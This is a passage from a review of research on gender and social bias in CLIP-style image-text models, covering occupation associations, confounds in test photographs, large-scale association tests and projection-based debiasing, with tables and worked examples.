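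That ratio alone cannot rule out chance. The four photographs in the table can be split into two pairs in three ways. For the nurse text, these splits give differences of 0.03, 0.00 and 0.02, which average 0.017. The real difference of 0.03 is 1.8 times that average, yet a random split would match it one time in three. Such matches are rarer in a larger sample, but Konavoor and colleagues do not report how much their shuffled averages varied.

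Some of the study's findings fit the stereotypes. In one model, "firefighter", "carpenter" and "truck driver" leaned most strongly male, and "nurse", "teacher" and "caregiver" most strongly female. But the category averages do not fit, since domestic labour leaned male and technical labour female. Five of the six category averages also lie outside their own confidence intervals, and a table lists 320 phrases while the text gives 150. Because of errors like these, the study adds little to the case beyond a clear method.

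### Object recognition compared with word2vec

In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall, Gustafson and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP directly with the word embedding word2vec on a much larger scale. They asked whether CLIP recognises an object equally well beside a man and a woman, and whether any difference follows the gender associations in word2vec.

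Hall and colleagues took their photographs from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled the objects in each picture. They kept pictures whose labels identified people of only one gender, through words such as "groom" or "wife", and kinds of object that appeared in at least 50 pictures of each group. This left 25,215 photographs and 408 kinds of object.

Hall and colleagues measured recognition by average precision. CLIP ranks all the photographs by how well they match a word such as "necktie". At each photograph that contains a necktie, one calculates the share of photographs ranked so far that contain one, and the average of these shares is the average precision. If only two photographs contain neckties, the result is (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1 when they rank first and second, and (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75 when they rank first and fourth. Hall and colleagues calculated average precision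 separately for photographs of men and of women and subtracted one from the other.

CLIP recognised many objects more accurately in photographs of one gender than the other. For example, its average precision for neckties was higher in photographs of men. Detic, which draws boxes around objects, and LSeg, which labels every pixel, are both built on CLIP and often showed gaps in the same direction. Averaging over all objects hid most of these differences, because gaps favouring men offset gaps favouring women.

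The researchers then used word2vec vectors trained on Google News to calculate each object's average cosine similarity to male words, minus its average similarity to the corresponding female words, such as "woman" and "girl". If "necktie" was closer to the male words and CLIP also recognised neckties better in pictures of men, the two measures matched. Hall and colleagues report that the gaps in all three vision models correspond to the associations in word2vec, and conclude that language can contribute to social bias in such systems.

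This is the only comparison of its kind across hundreds of everyday objects, and it extends the question beyond occupations. The strength of the agreement is unclear because the paper gives no correlation and no count of matching objects. It marks agreement by colour in a chart of the objects with the largest gaps. Since the comparison uses only the direction of each gap, about half the objects would agree by chance.

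The measure itself could also produce some agreement. Average precision is higher when an object is common, regardless of how well a program recognises it. If 10% of the photographs of men and 2% of the photographs of women contain a necktie, a program that ranked the pictures at random would score about 0.10 for men and 0.02 for women. Objects that are more common beside men would therefore tend to score higher for men, and the names of many of these objects probably lie close to male words in the news. Hall and colleagues describe no correction for this.

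They repeated the experiment on COCO, with 1,412 photographs and 76 kinds of object. For CLIP, 20 objects had a gap of more than 5 points in the same direction in both collections, and for Detic 15 did. These gaps are therefore not specific to Visual Genome, though neckties are probably rarer on women in both collections.

Hall and colleagues also looked for the causes of individual gaps and found some that had little to do with stereotypes in language. Visual Genome's annotators had labelled halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck, as "necktie". A program that recognises only ordinary neckties will miss these swimsuits, which women wear more often. Hair may be easier to recognise in pictures of women because it is often longer and fills more of the picture.

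A second measure, the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is harder to interpret. Hall and colleagues found that this mismatch often differed by gender in Detic and LSeg. They define a larger value as a worse mismatch, but then read a larger value for men as better performance for men. It is therefore unclear which gender these gaps favor, and whether they agree with word2vec.

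Hall and colleagues found that CLIP's performance and word2vec's associations often divide objects by gender in the same way. Even perfect agreement would not show that CLIP's performance gaps came from language. CLIP's text encoder learned from captions, not from Google's news vectors, and both models could reflect the fact that men wear more neckties.

### "Doctor" and "nurse" on the same photographs

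Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, repeated the occupation test of Bolukbasi and colleagues in CLIP, first with text and then with photographs. For each of 12 occupations, they compared the plain word with two gendered phrases. If "nurse" is closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse", it leans female. Nine of their results were:

| Occupation | Cosine with "male …" | Cosine with "female …" | Difference |
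|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 0.971 | 0.919 | +0.052 |
| chemist | 0.962 | 0.923 | +0.039 |
| architect | 0.957 | 0.924 | +0.033 |
| doctor | 0.962 | 0.947 | +0.015 |
| teacher | 0.962 | 0.947 | +0.015 |
| librarian | 0.962 | 0.951 | +0.011 |
| hairdresser | 0.951 | 0.958 | −0.007 |
| receptionist | 0.954 | 0.962 | −0.008 |
| nurse | 0.951 | 0.973 | −0.022 |

The order is close to what a word embedding gives, with firefighters at one end and receptionists and nurses at the other. The signs match less well, since nine of the 12 occupations lean male, including "teacher" and "librarian", and "librarian" was among the most female occupations in the Google News vectors. Adding "female" may change a phrase more than adding "male" does, which would shift every occupation in the same direction. In that case, the ranking is more informative than whether a score is above or below zero. In the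 ranking, "doctor" is no more male than "teacher".

For photographs, Kuchlous and colleagues collected pictures of male doctors, female doctors, male nurses and female nurses from Google Images. They scored every picture against both "doctor" and "nurse":

| Text | Pictures of men | Pictures of women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" | 0.800 | 0.780 | +0.020 |
| "nurse" | 0.772 | 0.833 | −0.061 |

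The strength of this design is that it uses the same pictures for both words. If the pictures of men had scored higher for "doctor" only because they were clearer, they would have scored higher for "nurse" as well. Instead, the pictures of women did. The difference between the two rows, 0.020 + 0.061 = 0.081, cannot come from anything that raises or lowers a picture's score equally for both words. This pattern matches the old analogy of "doctor" with "he" and "nurse" with "she", but it doesn't depend on the search rules that made the analogy hard to trust.

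The men in the nurse pictures may have looked less like nurses for reasons other than their sex, such as different uniforms or equipment. Search results for "female nurse" might also include costumes. The paper doesn't give the number of photographs or a margin of error, and it covers only two occupations. A stronger test would change only the person's apparent sex in each photograph.

The gap matters in practice because developers use CLIP to grade image generators. CLIPScore, a common metric, measures how well a generated picture matches its prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues write that a generator that draws only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5% higher than a balanced one. Their table implies smaller advantages for each job, which exceed 5% only when added together. For "doctor", men alone score 0.800 and an even mixture 0.790, a difference of 1.3%. For "nurse", women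 alone score 0.833 and an even mixture 0.803, a difference of 3.8%.

Kuchlous and colleagues corrected for the unevenness by scoring each picture against both "male doctor" and "female doctor" and keeping the higher score. The grade then stayed roughly the same whatever the proportion of men. This supports their explanation, because removing the plain word "doctor" from the calculation removed most of the unevenness.

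"Bias Begets Bias" also tries to prove that a bias among texts implies a bias between texts and images. Suppose that CLIP's grades are right on average to within α for each sex, and that pictures of male doctors lie within a distance ε of the text "male doctor", and likewise for women. Suppose also that both groups of pictures truly match "doctor" equally well. Then

|cos(doctor, male doctor) − cos(doctor, female doctor)| ≤ 4α + 2ε

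If the difference on the left is larger than 2ε, the grades must be biased. The proof is sound, but the modality gap makes it almost useless for CLIP. The gap of 0.82 that Liang and colleagues measured means that a picture and its caption are on average at least that far apart. This makes ε at least 0.82 and the right side at least 1.64, while the largest difference Kuchlous and colleagues measured is 0.052. One therefore has to measure the association with photographs, as Kuchlous and colleagues did, rather than infer it from the association with text.

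### Word vectors inside an image generator

Kuchlous and colleagues also tested whether a bias in a word embedding can pass into generated pictures when the training pictures are balanced. They trained a small image generator on 36,000 synthetic pictures of nurses, philosophers and people with no particular job, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. To tell the generator what to draw, they used the Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied. In those vectors, "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with "woman" and 0.26 with "man", while "philosopher" has 0.18 with "woman" and 0.29 with "man".

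Two people then sorted the generated pictures, leaving out those too poor to judge:

| Word given to the generator | Usable pictures | Share showing women |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | 109 | 59.6% |
| person | 139 | 50.4% |
| philosopher | 130 | 44.6% |

The gender skews in the generated pictures run in the same direction as those in the word embedding, and the training pictures cannot explain them. But the samples are small. If the generator were equally likely to draw a man or a woman, a split as uneven as the one for nurses would occur about one time in 18, and a split as uneven as the one for philosophers about one time in four. The experiment therefore suggests, but does not establish, that gendered word vectors can skew a generator's pictures even when its training pictures do not.

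### Associations beyond occupation

CLIP also holds associations unrelated to jobs. In 2022 Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan reported that CLIP and two similar models linked American identity more strongly with photographs of White people than with photographs of Asian, Black or Latino people. Mandal and colleagues describe another study of CLIP, on sexual objectification, by Wolfe, Caliskan and others. In it, CLIP associated pictures of women more with words about sex and pictures of men more with business and science.

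Janghorbani and de Melo built MMBias, a collection of about 3,500 Flickr pictures and 350 English phrases covering religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation. They list fifteen words that stood out for each group when they tested CLIP. Eleven of the words for Islam were unpleasant, including "terrorist" and "oppression", compared with only two for Christianity, for which "saint" and "saintly" had the strongest scores. The list for Mexicans included "undocumented" and "illegal", and the list for Americans included "honorable" and "awesome". Since the pictures came from keyword searches, some of these words may fit the scenes that photographers chose rather than the people in them.

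## The case that the associations change with modality, model and test images

Much of the evidence that CLIP holds the same associations as word embeddings comes from a few versions of CLIP and a single set of pictures. Wider comparisons suggest that the associations carry over only partly. Some reverse when pictures replace words, and their strength depends on the data a model was trained on. A test that compares photographs of men and women also compares the smiles, objects and backgrounds in them. However, the clearest reversals concern race and age, and the largest survey did not test associations between gender and careers.

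### 131 models and 26 tests

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran association tests on 131 CLIP models. Nine were from OpenAI, and the rest were open models trained by other groups. The full set ranged from 102 million to 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and covered 26 training datasets.

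Each test measured whether one group lay closer to pleasant things than another did, with a positive effect size meaning that the result matched the usual human pattern. Two baseline tests compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, and the others compared people by race, gender and age. For gender, the expected result was that women would lie closer to pleasant things than men would, as earlier research had found in language.

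The groups and the pleasant things can each be words or pictures, which gives four combinations. For pleasantness in pictures, the researchers used the 25 best-rated and 25 worst-rated of 900 images that 822 people had scored. The best-rated were mostly lakes, dogs and fireworks, and the worst-rated included fires, war and dead bodies. For words, they used the most and least pleasant words in a rated vocabulary, placed in sentences such as "This is the word …".

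Across 131 models and 26 tests, 78.86% of the 3,406 effect sizes were positive. Eight of the tests were about flowers and weapons, and their results were almost always as expected. If all of those results were positive, then about 69% of the results about people were positive, compared with the 50% that chance alone would give.

| Expected to be more pleasant | Average d | Standard deviation | Combinations in which the average reversed |
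|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers than insects | 1.34 | 0.45 | none |
| Instruments than weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 | none |
| Women than men | 0.36 | 0.46 | none |
| European Americans than African Americans | 0.25 | 0.55 | photographs of people with words |
| Young people than old people | 0.01 | 0.74 | photographs of people with words, and with pictures |

The average for age is close to zero because the results for names and photographs cancel out. Young people were closer to pleasant things when names represented the groups, but old people were closer when photographs did. Ghate and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that models may represent old-fashioned names poorly because they are rare in the training text, and that a photograph conveys more about age than a name does. The choice of pleasant words and pictures does not seem to explain the reversal, because the older word and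 picture lists that they tried first gave largely the same directions.

For gender, the average was positive in all four combinations, so the survey is evidence that the association is stable. However, the standard deviation was larger than the average, so many individual results must have been negative.

A positive pleasantness score on the gender test neither confirms nor contradicts the ranking of occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported. A model that places women near "happy" and "generous" may still place men near "engineer". The two associations are compatible, since a stereotype of women as kind and caring is one reason people expect them to be nurses. One table in the paper's appendix lists men before women, which would reverse the meaning of the score's sign, but the main text puts women first, and its interpretation follows that order.

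### Which models score higher

To find out why models differ, Ghate and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay fixed. The factors were the number of parameters, the type of architecture, the family of training data and the number of training pairs. The regression also gave each category of test and combination of words and pictures its own baseline.

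The family of training data mattered most. The researchers compared each family with Conceptual 12M, a set of 12 million captioned images whose creators had replaced people's names with a "[PERSON]" token. They chose it as the reference because they expected it to produce the least bias. Models trained on other data had effect sizes that were higher by these amounts:

| Training data | Increase in d over Conceptual 12M | 95% interval |
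|---|---|---|
| DFN (a neural network chose the pairs) | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.84 |
| CommonPool | 0.40 | 0.19 to 0.61 |
| DataComp | 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.57 |
| OpenAI's data for the original CLIP | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| LAION | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.54 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.31 | 0.10 to 0.53 |
| YFCC15M (15 million pairs from Flickr) | 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.44 |

The number of parameters made almost no difference (0.01, p = 0.59). Architecture and dataset size were also not significant at the paper's strict cut-off of p < 0.01, but dataset size (p = 0.037) and one family of architectures (p = 0.041) would pass the more common cut-off of 0.05.

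Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for quality tends to amplify social bias, but their regression supports a weaker claim because it estimates one effect per dataset across all the tests, including those on flowers and weapons. A dataset that teaches a model to tell pleasant pictures from unpleasant ones more reliably would raise those scores without increasing its social bias. The two datasets with the lowest scores, Conceptual 12M and YFCC15M, are also among the smallest, so their models may have learned less. Apart from DFN and these two, the datasets in the table are within 0.09 of one another, well inside the margin of error.

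The associations also vary with model performance. Ghate and colleagues compared effect sizes with the models' scores on VTAB+, a set of 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. Models that performed better had stronger associations for flowers and insects (correlations of 0.44 to 0.69) and for instruments and weapons (0.71 to 0.82), which look more like knowledge than bias. For race, the one clear positive correlation was 0.35, in a test that used only images. For gender, the correlation was −0.51 when the test compared photographs of people with words and −0.27 when it used only words, so the more capable models favoured women less. They may have favoured men, as the paper implies, or just been closer to neutral, since a correlation does not show whether a model's effect size is positive or negative.

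Other studies agree that the data matter but disagree that size is irrelevant. Al Sahili and colleagues compared OpenAI's models with OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. A larger encoder reduced gender skew in OpenAI's models but increased it in the OpenCLIP models. A regression with one coefficient for size would average these opposite effects and could find no effect. Al Sahili and colleagues also found that expanding LAION from 400 million to 2 billion pairs increased bias. Hugo Berg and colleagues had earlier found that larger datasets were associated with less bias across nine models. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, a study of 43 CLIP models, found that human-like impressions of invisible traits, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset.

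It can even be uncertain which dataset gives more gender skew. In their published abstract, Al Sahili and colleagues report less skew with LAION than with the same amount of OpenAI's data, but *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises their study as finding more.

Whether filtering helps or harms also depends on what one measures. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026) tested 194 models on pictures with misleading cues and recorded each model's accuracy on the group of pictures it handled worst. Curated training data improved that accuracy by up to 25% compared with uncurated data of similar size. They measured errors on a task, while Ghate and colleagues measured distances between vectors, so both results can hold. But a developer who picked a dataset by one measure could do badly on the other.

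### Careers in pictures, science in words

In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) ran the iEAT tests on CLIP's image encoder and the matching SEAT tests on its text encoder. In the image tests, men were significantly closer to careers and women to family, the same association that Caliskan and colleagues had found in GloVe.

For science and the liberal arts, the score for images was small, positive and not significant, while the score for text was large, negative and significant. *Supplementary Materials for Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2025) lists the groups in the order male, female, science, liberal arts, so a positive score means that men are associated with science. The negative score means that CLIP's text encoder placed male terms closer to the arts and female terms closer to science. In GloVe, the same comparison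 had followed the stereotype.

This is the best single piece of evidence that a well-known gender association can fail to carry over, but it comes from one test with eight sentences for each group and each subject. Zhang and colleagues ran six tests on each of two encoders and counted any result with p below 0.1 as significant, so on average about one of the twelve would pass by chance.

The result seems to conflict with Mandal and colleagues' finding that CLIP's text encoder ranks occupations much as the labour market does. One possible explanation is that captions mostly describe visible things, such as mechanics and nurses, and not "science" or "literature". If so, associations with visible jobs would carry over better than associations with fields of study. As far as these studies show, nobody has tested this with longer word lists.

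Zhang and colleagues conclude from the mismatch that removing bias from CLIP can damage the match between pictures and captions if a method changes only one of the two encoders, or changes both in the same way, as most methods do. Their method trains a small network to estimate the biased part of each vector, then subtracts that part. Training aims to make the biased part of a photograph resemble the biased part of its caption, judged by their similarities to a large stock of other vectors. It also aims to make captions such as "a photo of a middle-aged white male" and "a photo of a middle-aged white female" interchangeable after the subtraction, while pictures and captions continue to match as before.

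They measured the outcome with MaxSkew, a score for search results. For a neutral query such as "a photo of a kind person", take the 1,000 best-matching pictures, find the share of the more common gender, divide it by one half and take the natural logarithm. An even split gives 0, and a split of 62 to 38 gives ln(0.62/0.50) = 0.22. These are average scores for one version of CLIP, with the method trained on FairFace, a collection of labelled faces:

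| | Gender skew on FairFace | Gender skew on FACET (full-body photographs) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.218 | 0.478 | 68.31% |
| Full method | 0.080 | 0.446 | 68.05% |
| Method without aligning the two biases | 0.095 | 0.436 | 67.84% |

The method worked well on faces and preserved accuracy, but it barely changed the results for full-body photographs. Aligning the image and text biases helped little with gender but more with race, where the skew on FairFace fell from 0.528 to 0.353 with alignment and only to 0.492 without it. So the two encoders do differ in their biases, but this difference was not the main obstacle to removing gender skew.

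Gender skew also varies with the test images. In the first row of the table, one unaltered model had a skew of 0.218 on FairFace and 0.478 on FACET. Its skew on a third collection, UTKFace, was 0.114. These correspond to splits of roughly 62–38, 81–19 and 56–44. Some of the difference may come from the formula, which assumes an equal split even if a collection contains more men than women, and the rest must come from what the photographs show.

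### What a photograph shows besides gender

Photographs of women and men differ in many ways that have little to do with the people in them. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, measured how well these differences predict gender. They removed parts of the pictures in COCO and OpenImages, another large photograph collection, and trained a new classifier on each altered version to tell pictures of women from pictures of men. The gender labels reflect how other people perceived or described the person.

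They scored each classifier by its AUC. Pick one picture of a woman and one of a man at random, and the AUC is the probability that the classifier rates the first as more likely to show a woman. Guessing gives 50%. For COCO, the results included:

| What the classifier could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| Everything outside the person's outline | 79.6% |
| Everything outside a box around the person | 70.8% |
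| A list of the objects present, and no picture | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette on a black background | 74.8% |
| The positions of the joints, with size and location evened out | 58.0% |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0% |

A classifier can predict gender better than chance from just three numbers describing a picture's colour. Meister and colleagues think this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while pictures of women are more often close-ups. Women filled 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. The objects that best predicted a man included skateboards, ties and snowboards, and those that best predicted a woman included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears. The cues also carry over to another collection, as a classifier trained on COCO with the people covered by boxes still reached 60.7% on OpenImages.

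An AUC of 58% indicates a weak clue, right for only 58 pairs in 100. The experiment also shows only what information the photographs contain, and CLIP might ignore much of it. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by altering the test pictures in ways that left the person's gender recognisable and then measuring the bias again. It used four picture collections, each with equal numbers of men and women, five CLIP-type models, and neutral queries about jobs and character traits.

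Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the gender skew by between 3% and 22%, depending on the model and the collection. Slightly blurring the background changed it by between 4% and 43%, and strong blurring by up to 51%. Shifting the colours usually changed it by less than 5%, and altering the brightness had an even smaller effect. For the query "a photo of an unkind person", one model's ten best matches before and after a slight blur had only one picture in common. The models' ranking from least to most biased also changed, which is a problem for anyone who uses such a test to choose between them.

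Hirota and colleagues conclude that these tests reflect the models' reactions to irrelevant features "rather than actual gender bias". Their numbers don't support so strong a conclusion, because they give the size of each change without its direction. If backgrounds had created the skew, blurring them should have lowered it, but a reported shift of 20% could mean that the skew fell or rose. Most of the changes were below 25%, which leaves most of the skew in place. The experiment does show that a difference of 10% or 20% between two models means little.

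### Faces that differ in one respect

The pictures of men and women still show different people even when their surroundings are altered. Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, avoided this by using artificial faces. They started with 100 random faces from an image generator and made a female and a male version of each in three races (Asian, Black and White), keeping the six versions otherwise as similar as possible. They then varied the age, smile, lighting and angle of each version one at a time, producing 18,000 pictures. Nine people checked each picture to make sure the changes had worked.

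The researchers compared the faces with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person", using adjectives that psychologists use to study first impressions. They subtracted each face's similarity to "a photo of a person" from each of its scores. This matters because Asian women scored highest on that plain phrase and Black men lowest.

Gender, race and age all affected CLIP's judgments even with everything else held constant, so backgrounds and poses cannot fully explain the associations. But smiling affected the scores more than age did, and lighting affected them about as much as age. Swapping one face for another of the same sex, race and age affected them most. The results of a test with a few dozen photographs may therefore depend on which people are in them.

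Poor lighting lowered a face's similarity to both flattering and unflattering words, so comparing two words on the same pictures largely removes its effect. This may be why changing the brightness made so little difference to Hirota and colleagues' results. Smiling raised a face's similarity to positive words and lowered its similarity to negative ones, so the same comparison would not remove its effect. Smiles could therefore have affected Kuchlous and colleagues' results with doctor and nurse pictures. If the women smiled more than the men and CLIP links smiling with nurses, "nurse" would score higher for the women even if CLIP did not react to their sex.

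For example, suppose 70% of the women and 40% of the men in an image collection are smiling, and a smile adds 0.02 to a picture's cosine with "a friendly person". Smiling then raises the average cosine by 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 for the women and 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 for the men. The difference of 0.006 would look like a gender association, but it would disappear if the test used only smiling faces.

A smile can also change which group scores highest. Among all the groups, frowning Black women had the lowest scores for competence, and broadly smiling Black women had the highest. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions if they used different photographs.

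Uncontrolled photographs can also hide an association, so a weak result from them is poor evidence that a model is neutral. CLIP rated the artificial faces of White and Black women as less competent with age, but rated those of men about the same at every age. When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on 38,744 real photographs from FairFace and 14,630 from UTKFace, the patterns were much less clear.

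The study of artificial faces also has limits. It covers one version of CLIP and no occupations, and small differences in brightness remained between the groups. Because the generator learned from real photographs, it may also add make-up or soften the light when it turns a man into a woman, which would bring back cues that the design was meant to exclude.

### Whether the cues are part of the stereotype

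Researchers who treat smiles and backgrounds as sources of error assume these cues can be separated from gender. The opposing view is that a stereotype consists largely of such cues. If CLIP associates "nurse" with smiles, indoor settings and close-ups, and photographs of women have these features more often than those of men, then photographs of women will lie closer to "nurse" even if CLIP does not detect that they show women.

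Gonen and Goldberg took a similar view of word embeddings. Female-leaning words still surround "nurse" after hard debiasing, and they counted this as bias that the method had missed. By the same reasoning, if a kitchen in a woman's photograph moves the image's embedding closer to "housekeeper", that is a form of indirect bias. Blurring the kitchen keeps the test from detecting this bias but doesn't remove it from the model.

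Some of the critics' own findings support this reply. Meister and colleagues write that differences between pictures of men and women can represent "historically important distinctions", and that whether a cue is acceptable depends on the use. They also examined a method that erases gender from photographs and found that 76.8% of the pixels it removed lay outside the person, in parts of the scene that an object-recognition system may need. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge the danger of "overadjustment", in which removing everything that correlates with gender also removes informative parts of the picture.

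Separating two questions resolves part of the disagreement. The first is how CLIP would score the same photograph if only the person's sex were different. Answering it requires controlled pictures like Hausladen and colleagues', and it is the fairer test of whether the model reacts to gender itself. The second is how CLIP scores the photographs of men and women that people actually take. Ordinary photographs suit this question because someone who searches for "nurse" gets pictures that include smiles and backgrounds.

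But the reply does not apply to every result. A visual cue is part of a model's stereotype only if the model learned it, and some cues come from the choice of test images. If a search engine supplied studio portraits of women and action shots of men, the score reflects that difference in the pictures. This is a concern for Ross and colleagues' first results, in which one model's association was strong with pictures from Google and almost absent with pictures from COCO. An association that appears in several image collections, and also in faces that differ only in sex, is much harder to attribute to the photographs.

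## Whether image-text embeddings have a gender direction that can be removed

Bolukbasi and colleagues also claimed that gender in word embeddings lies mostly along one line, which an engineer can subtract. This claim holds only partly in CLIP. Adding and subtracting vectors sometimes gives sensible answers, and caption vectors seem to be roughly sums of parts, as a gender direction requires. Removing gender from captions halved the skew in one model's search results but barely changed another's. In photograph vectors, gender is spread over several directions, so a classifier can still recover it after an engineer removes one.

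### Arithmetic with pictures and captions

In *ZeroCap*, Tewel, Shalev and colleagues (2021) tried the "king" and "queen" kind of arithmetic with photographs. They took CLIP's vector for a picture of Barack Obama, subtracted the vector for a picture of the American flag and added the one for the German flag. They then had the language model GPT-2 write a caption, steering it at each step toward words that brought the caption closer to the computed vector. The caption was "Angela Merkel".

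They then built a benchmark of 320 such puzzles about countries, capitals, foods, leaders and companies. One puzzle adds the difference between pictures for Japan and sushi to a picture of a pizza, and the answer should include "Italy". The right word was among the first five in 28% to 33% of cases, depending on the type of puzzle. ClipCap, another captioning program that uses CLIP's vectors, scored 5% or less on four of the five types and 24% on leaders.

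The scoring was strict, since "US" counted as wrong if the expected answer was "USA". But a picture of a pizza may suggest Italy without any arithmetic, and the comparison with ClipCap doesn't rule this out. Linzen found a similar problem with words, where the nearest neighbour of "banana" is often "bananas". Some differences worked in only one direction. Going from a skateboard to a skateboard tournament produced "The event", while the reverse produced "schematic fossil view".

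Another benchmark, SIMAT, adds the difference between two text vectors to a photograph's vector and looks for the photograph closest to the result. For example, a man on a horse, minus "man" plus "woman", should lead to a woman on a horse. SIMAT has 6,000 images and 18,000 queries, according to *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022). In *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), CLIP scored 36.0 after further training with its usual loss, and about 42 when the loss included extra terms that shrink the modality gap. *Finetuning CLIP to Reason about Pairwise Differences* (2024) also reports better arithmetic among captions after training CLIP on differences between pairs. Ordinary contrastive training therefore produces some of this structure, but changing the training can produce more.

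Zbinden (2022), in the master's thesis *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, tried the king-and-queen example with CLIP. Zbinden added CLIP's text vectors for "An image of a man" and "An image of a queen", subtracted "An image of a woman" and passed the result to an image generator. The picture showed a man in a suit, as did the picture for "An image of a king". Zbinden generated 16 pictures from each vector and couldn't tell the two sets apart. However, a man in a suit could also illustrate "a man", which was one of the inputs. Word embeddings often return an input word when the software allows it, and a comparison with pictures of "a man" would show whether that happened here.

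None of these studies repeats the main 2016 test, in which crowd workers judged she–he analogies. The studies show that CLIP's vectors support some analogies, but they don't measure how many of its gendered analogies people would find sexist.

### Captions as sums of parts

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, tested the regularity behind analogies more directly. Consider captions that combine a gender with an occupation. Their vectors are sums of parts if

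u(male, doctor) = u₀ + u(male) + u(doctor)

and the same holds for every other combination, where u₀ is the average of all the vectors. Changing "male" to "female" then moves every caption by the same amount, which is what a gender direction requires. The parts are not the vectors of actual words. The part for "doctor" is the average of "male doctor" and "female doctor", minus u₀. Trager and colleagues call such parts "ideal words".

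They prove that the sum is exact only if the parts are independent in the model, given an image. For any given photograph, the odds of "male" against "female" would have to be the same in captions about doctors as in captions about nurses. Korchinski and colleagues made a similar assumption about words. A stereotype could violate this condition. If a photograph left the person's gender unclear, a biased model might rate "male doctor" as more likely than "female doctor" but "female nurse" as more likely than "male nurse".

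CLIP's caption vectors come fairly close to such sums. When Trager and colleagues plotted the vectors for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" in three dimensions, the points formed a shape with roughly parallel edges. They also tested the idea on MIT-States, a set of photographs labelled with an object and an attribute. The usual method compares each photograph with 28,175 captions, one for every combination. Using ideal words took only 360 vectors, one for each object and each attribute, and raised accuracy at naming the right combination from 7.7% to 11.5%. On another set, UT Zappos, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Treating the parts separately therefore loses little accuracy, at least for objects and their attributes.

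Image vectors also have preferred directions. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Jitian Zhao, Chenghui Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors of ImageNet photographs with randomly rotated copies of those vectors and found structure that chance could not explain. Pictures of random noise showed no such structure. The test did not involve gender, but the result makes it less likely that concept directions in CLIP are only a product of the methods used to find them.

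### Removing gender from captions

*Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) adapts hard debiasing to CLIP by changing only the caption embeddings. In principle this is enough, because if a caption embedding has no component along a direction, the image embedding's component along that direction cannot affect the dot product of the two.

The method starts with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". With these as the columns of a matrix A, the projection is

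P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying a caption's vector by P₀ removes everything that lies in the plane of the two columns. Hard debiasing would remove only the difference between them. P₀ also removes what the two captions share, such as the fact that both describe a photo of a person.

A few captions may not capture gender accurately, so Chuang and colleagues added a calibration step. It uses pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", which should become identical once gender is gone. The step finds the matrix P that minimises

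‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where S is the set of pairs, and zᵢ and zⱼ are the two vectors in a pair. The first term keeps P close to the original projection, and the second draws the members of each pair together. A larger λ gives the second term more weight. The solution is

P* = P₀ [I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ]⁻¹

This invented example uses three numbers per vector and a single pair. P₀ removes only the first number, for simplicity, and λ is 1,000, the paper's setting for classification.

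| | Original | After P₀ | After P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "male doctor" | (0.50, 0.30, 0.80) | (0, 0.30, 0.80) | (0, 0.19, 0.80) |
| "female doctor" | (−0.50, 0.10, 0.80) | (0, 0.10, 0.80) | (0, 0.19, 0.80) |
| Distance between them | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |

The two captions also differ in their second number, which P₀ doesn't change. The matrix in brackets corrects this by dividing each vector's component along the pair's full difference, (1, 0.2, 0), by 1,041.

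Chuang and colleagues tested both versions on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where CLIP had to label hair as blond or dark. They divided the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy for the worst group. Trager and colleagues later tried a simpler remedy on the same task. They replaced the caption for each hair colour with the average of its male and female versions. These are the results for one large version of CLIP:

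| | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 87.6% | 72.8% | 14.9 |
| Projection only | 87.0% | 71.1% | 15.9 |
| Projection with calibration | 86.2% | 76.1% | 10.1 |
| Averaging male and female captions | 85.5% | 83.9% | 1.6 |

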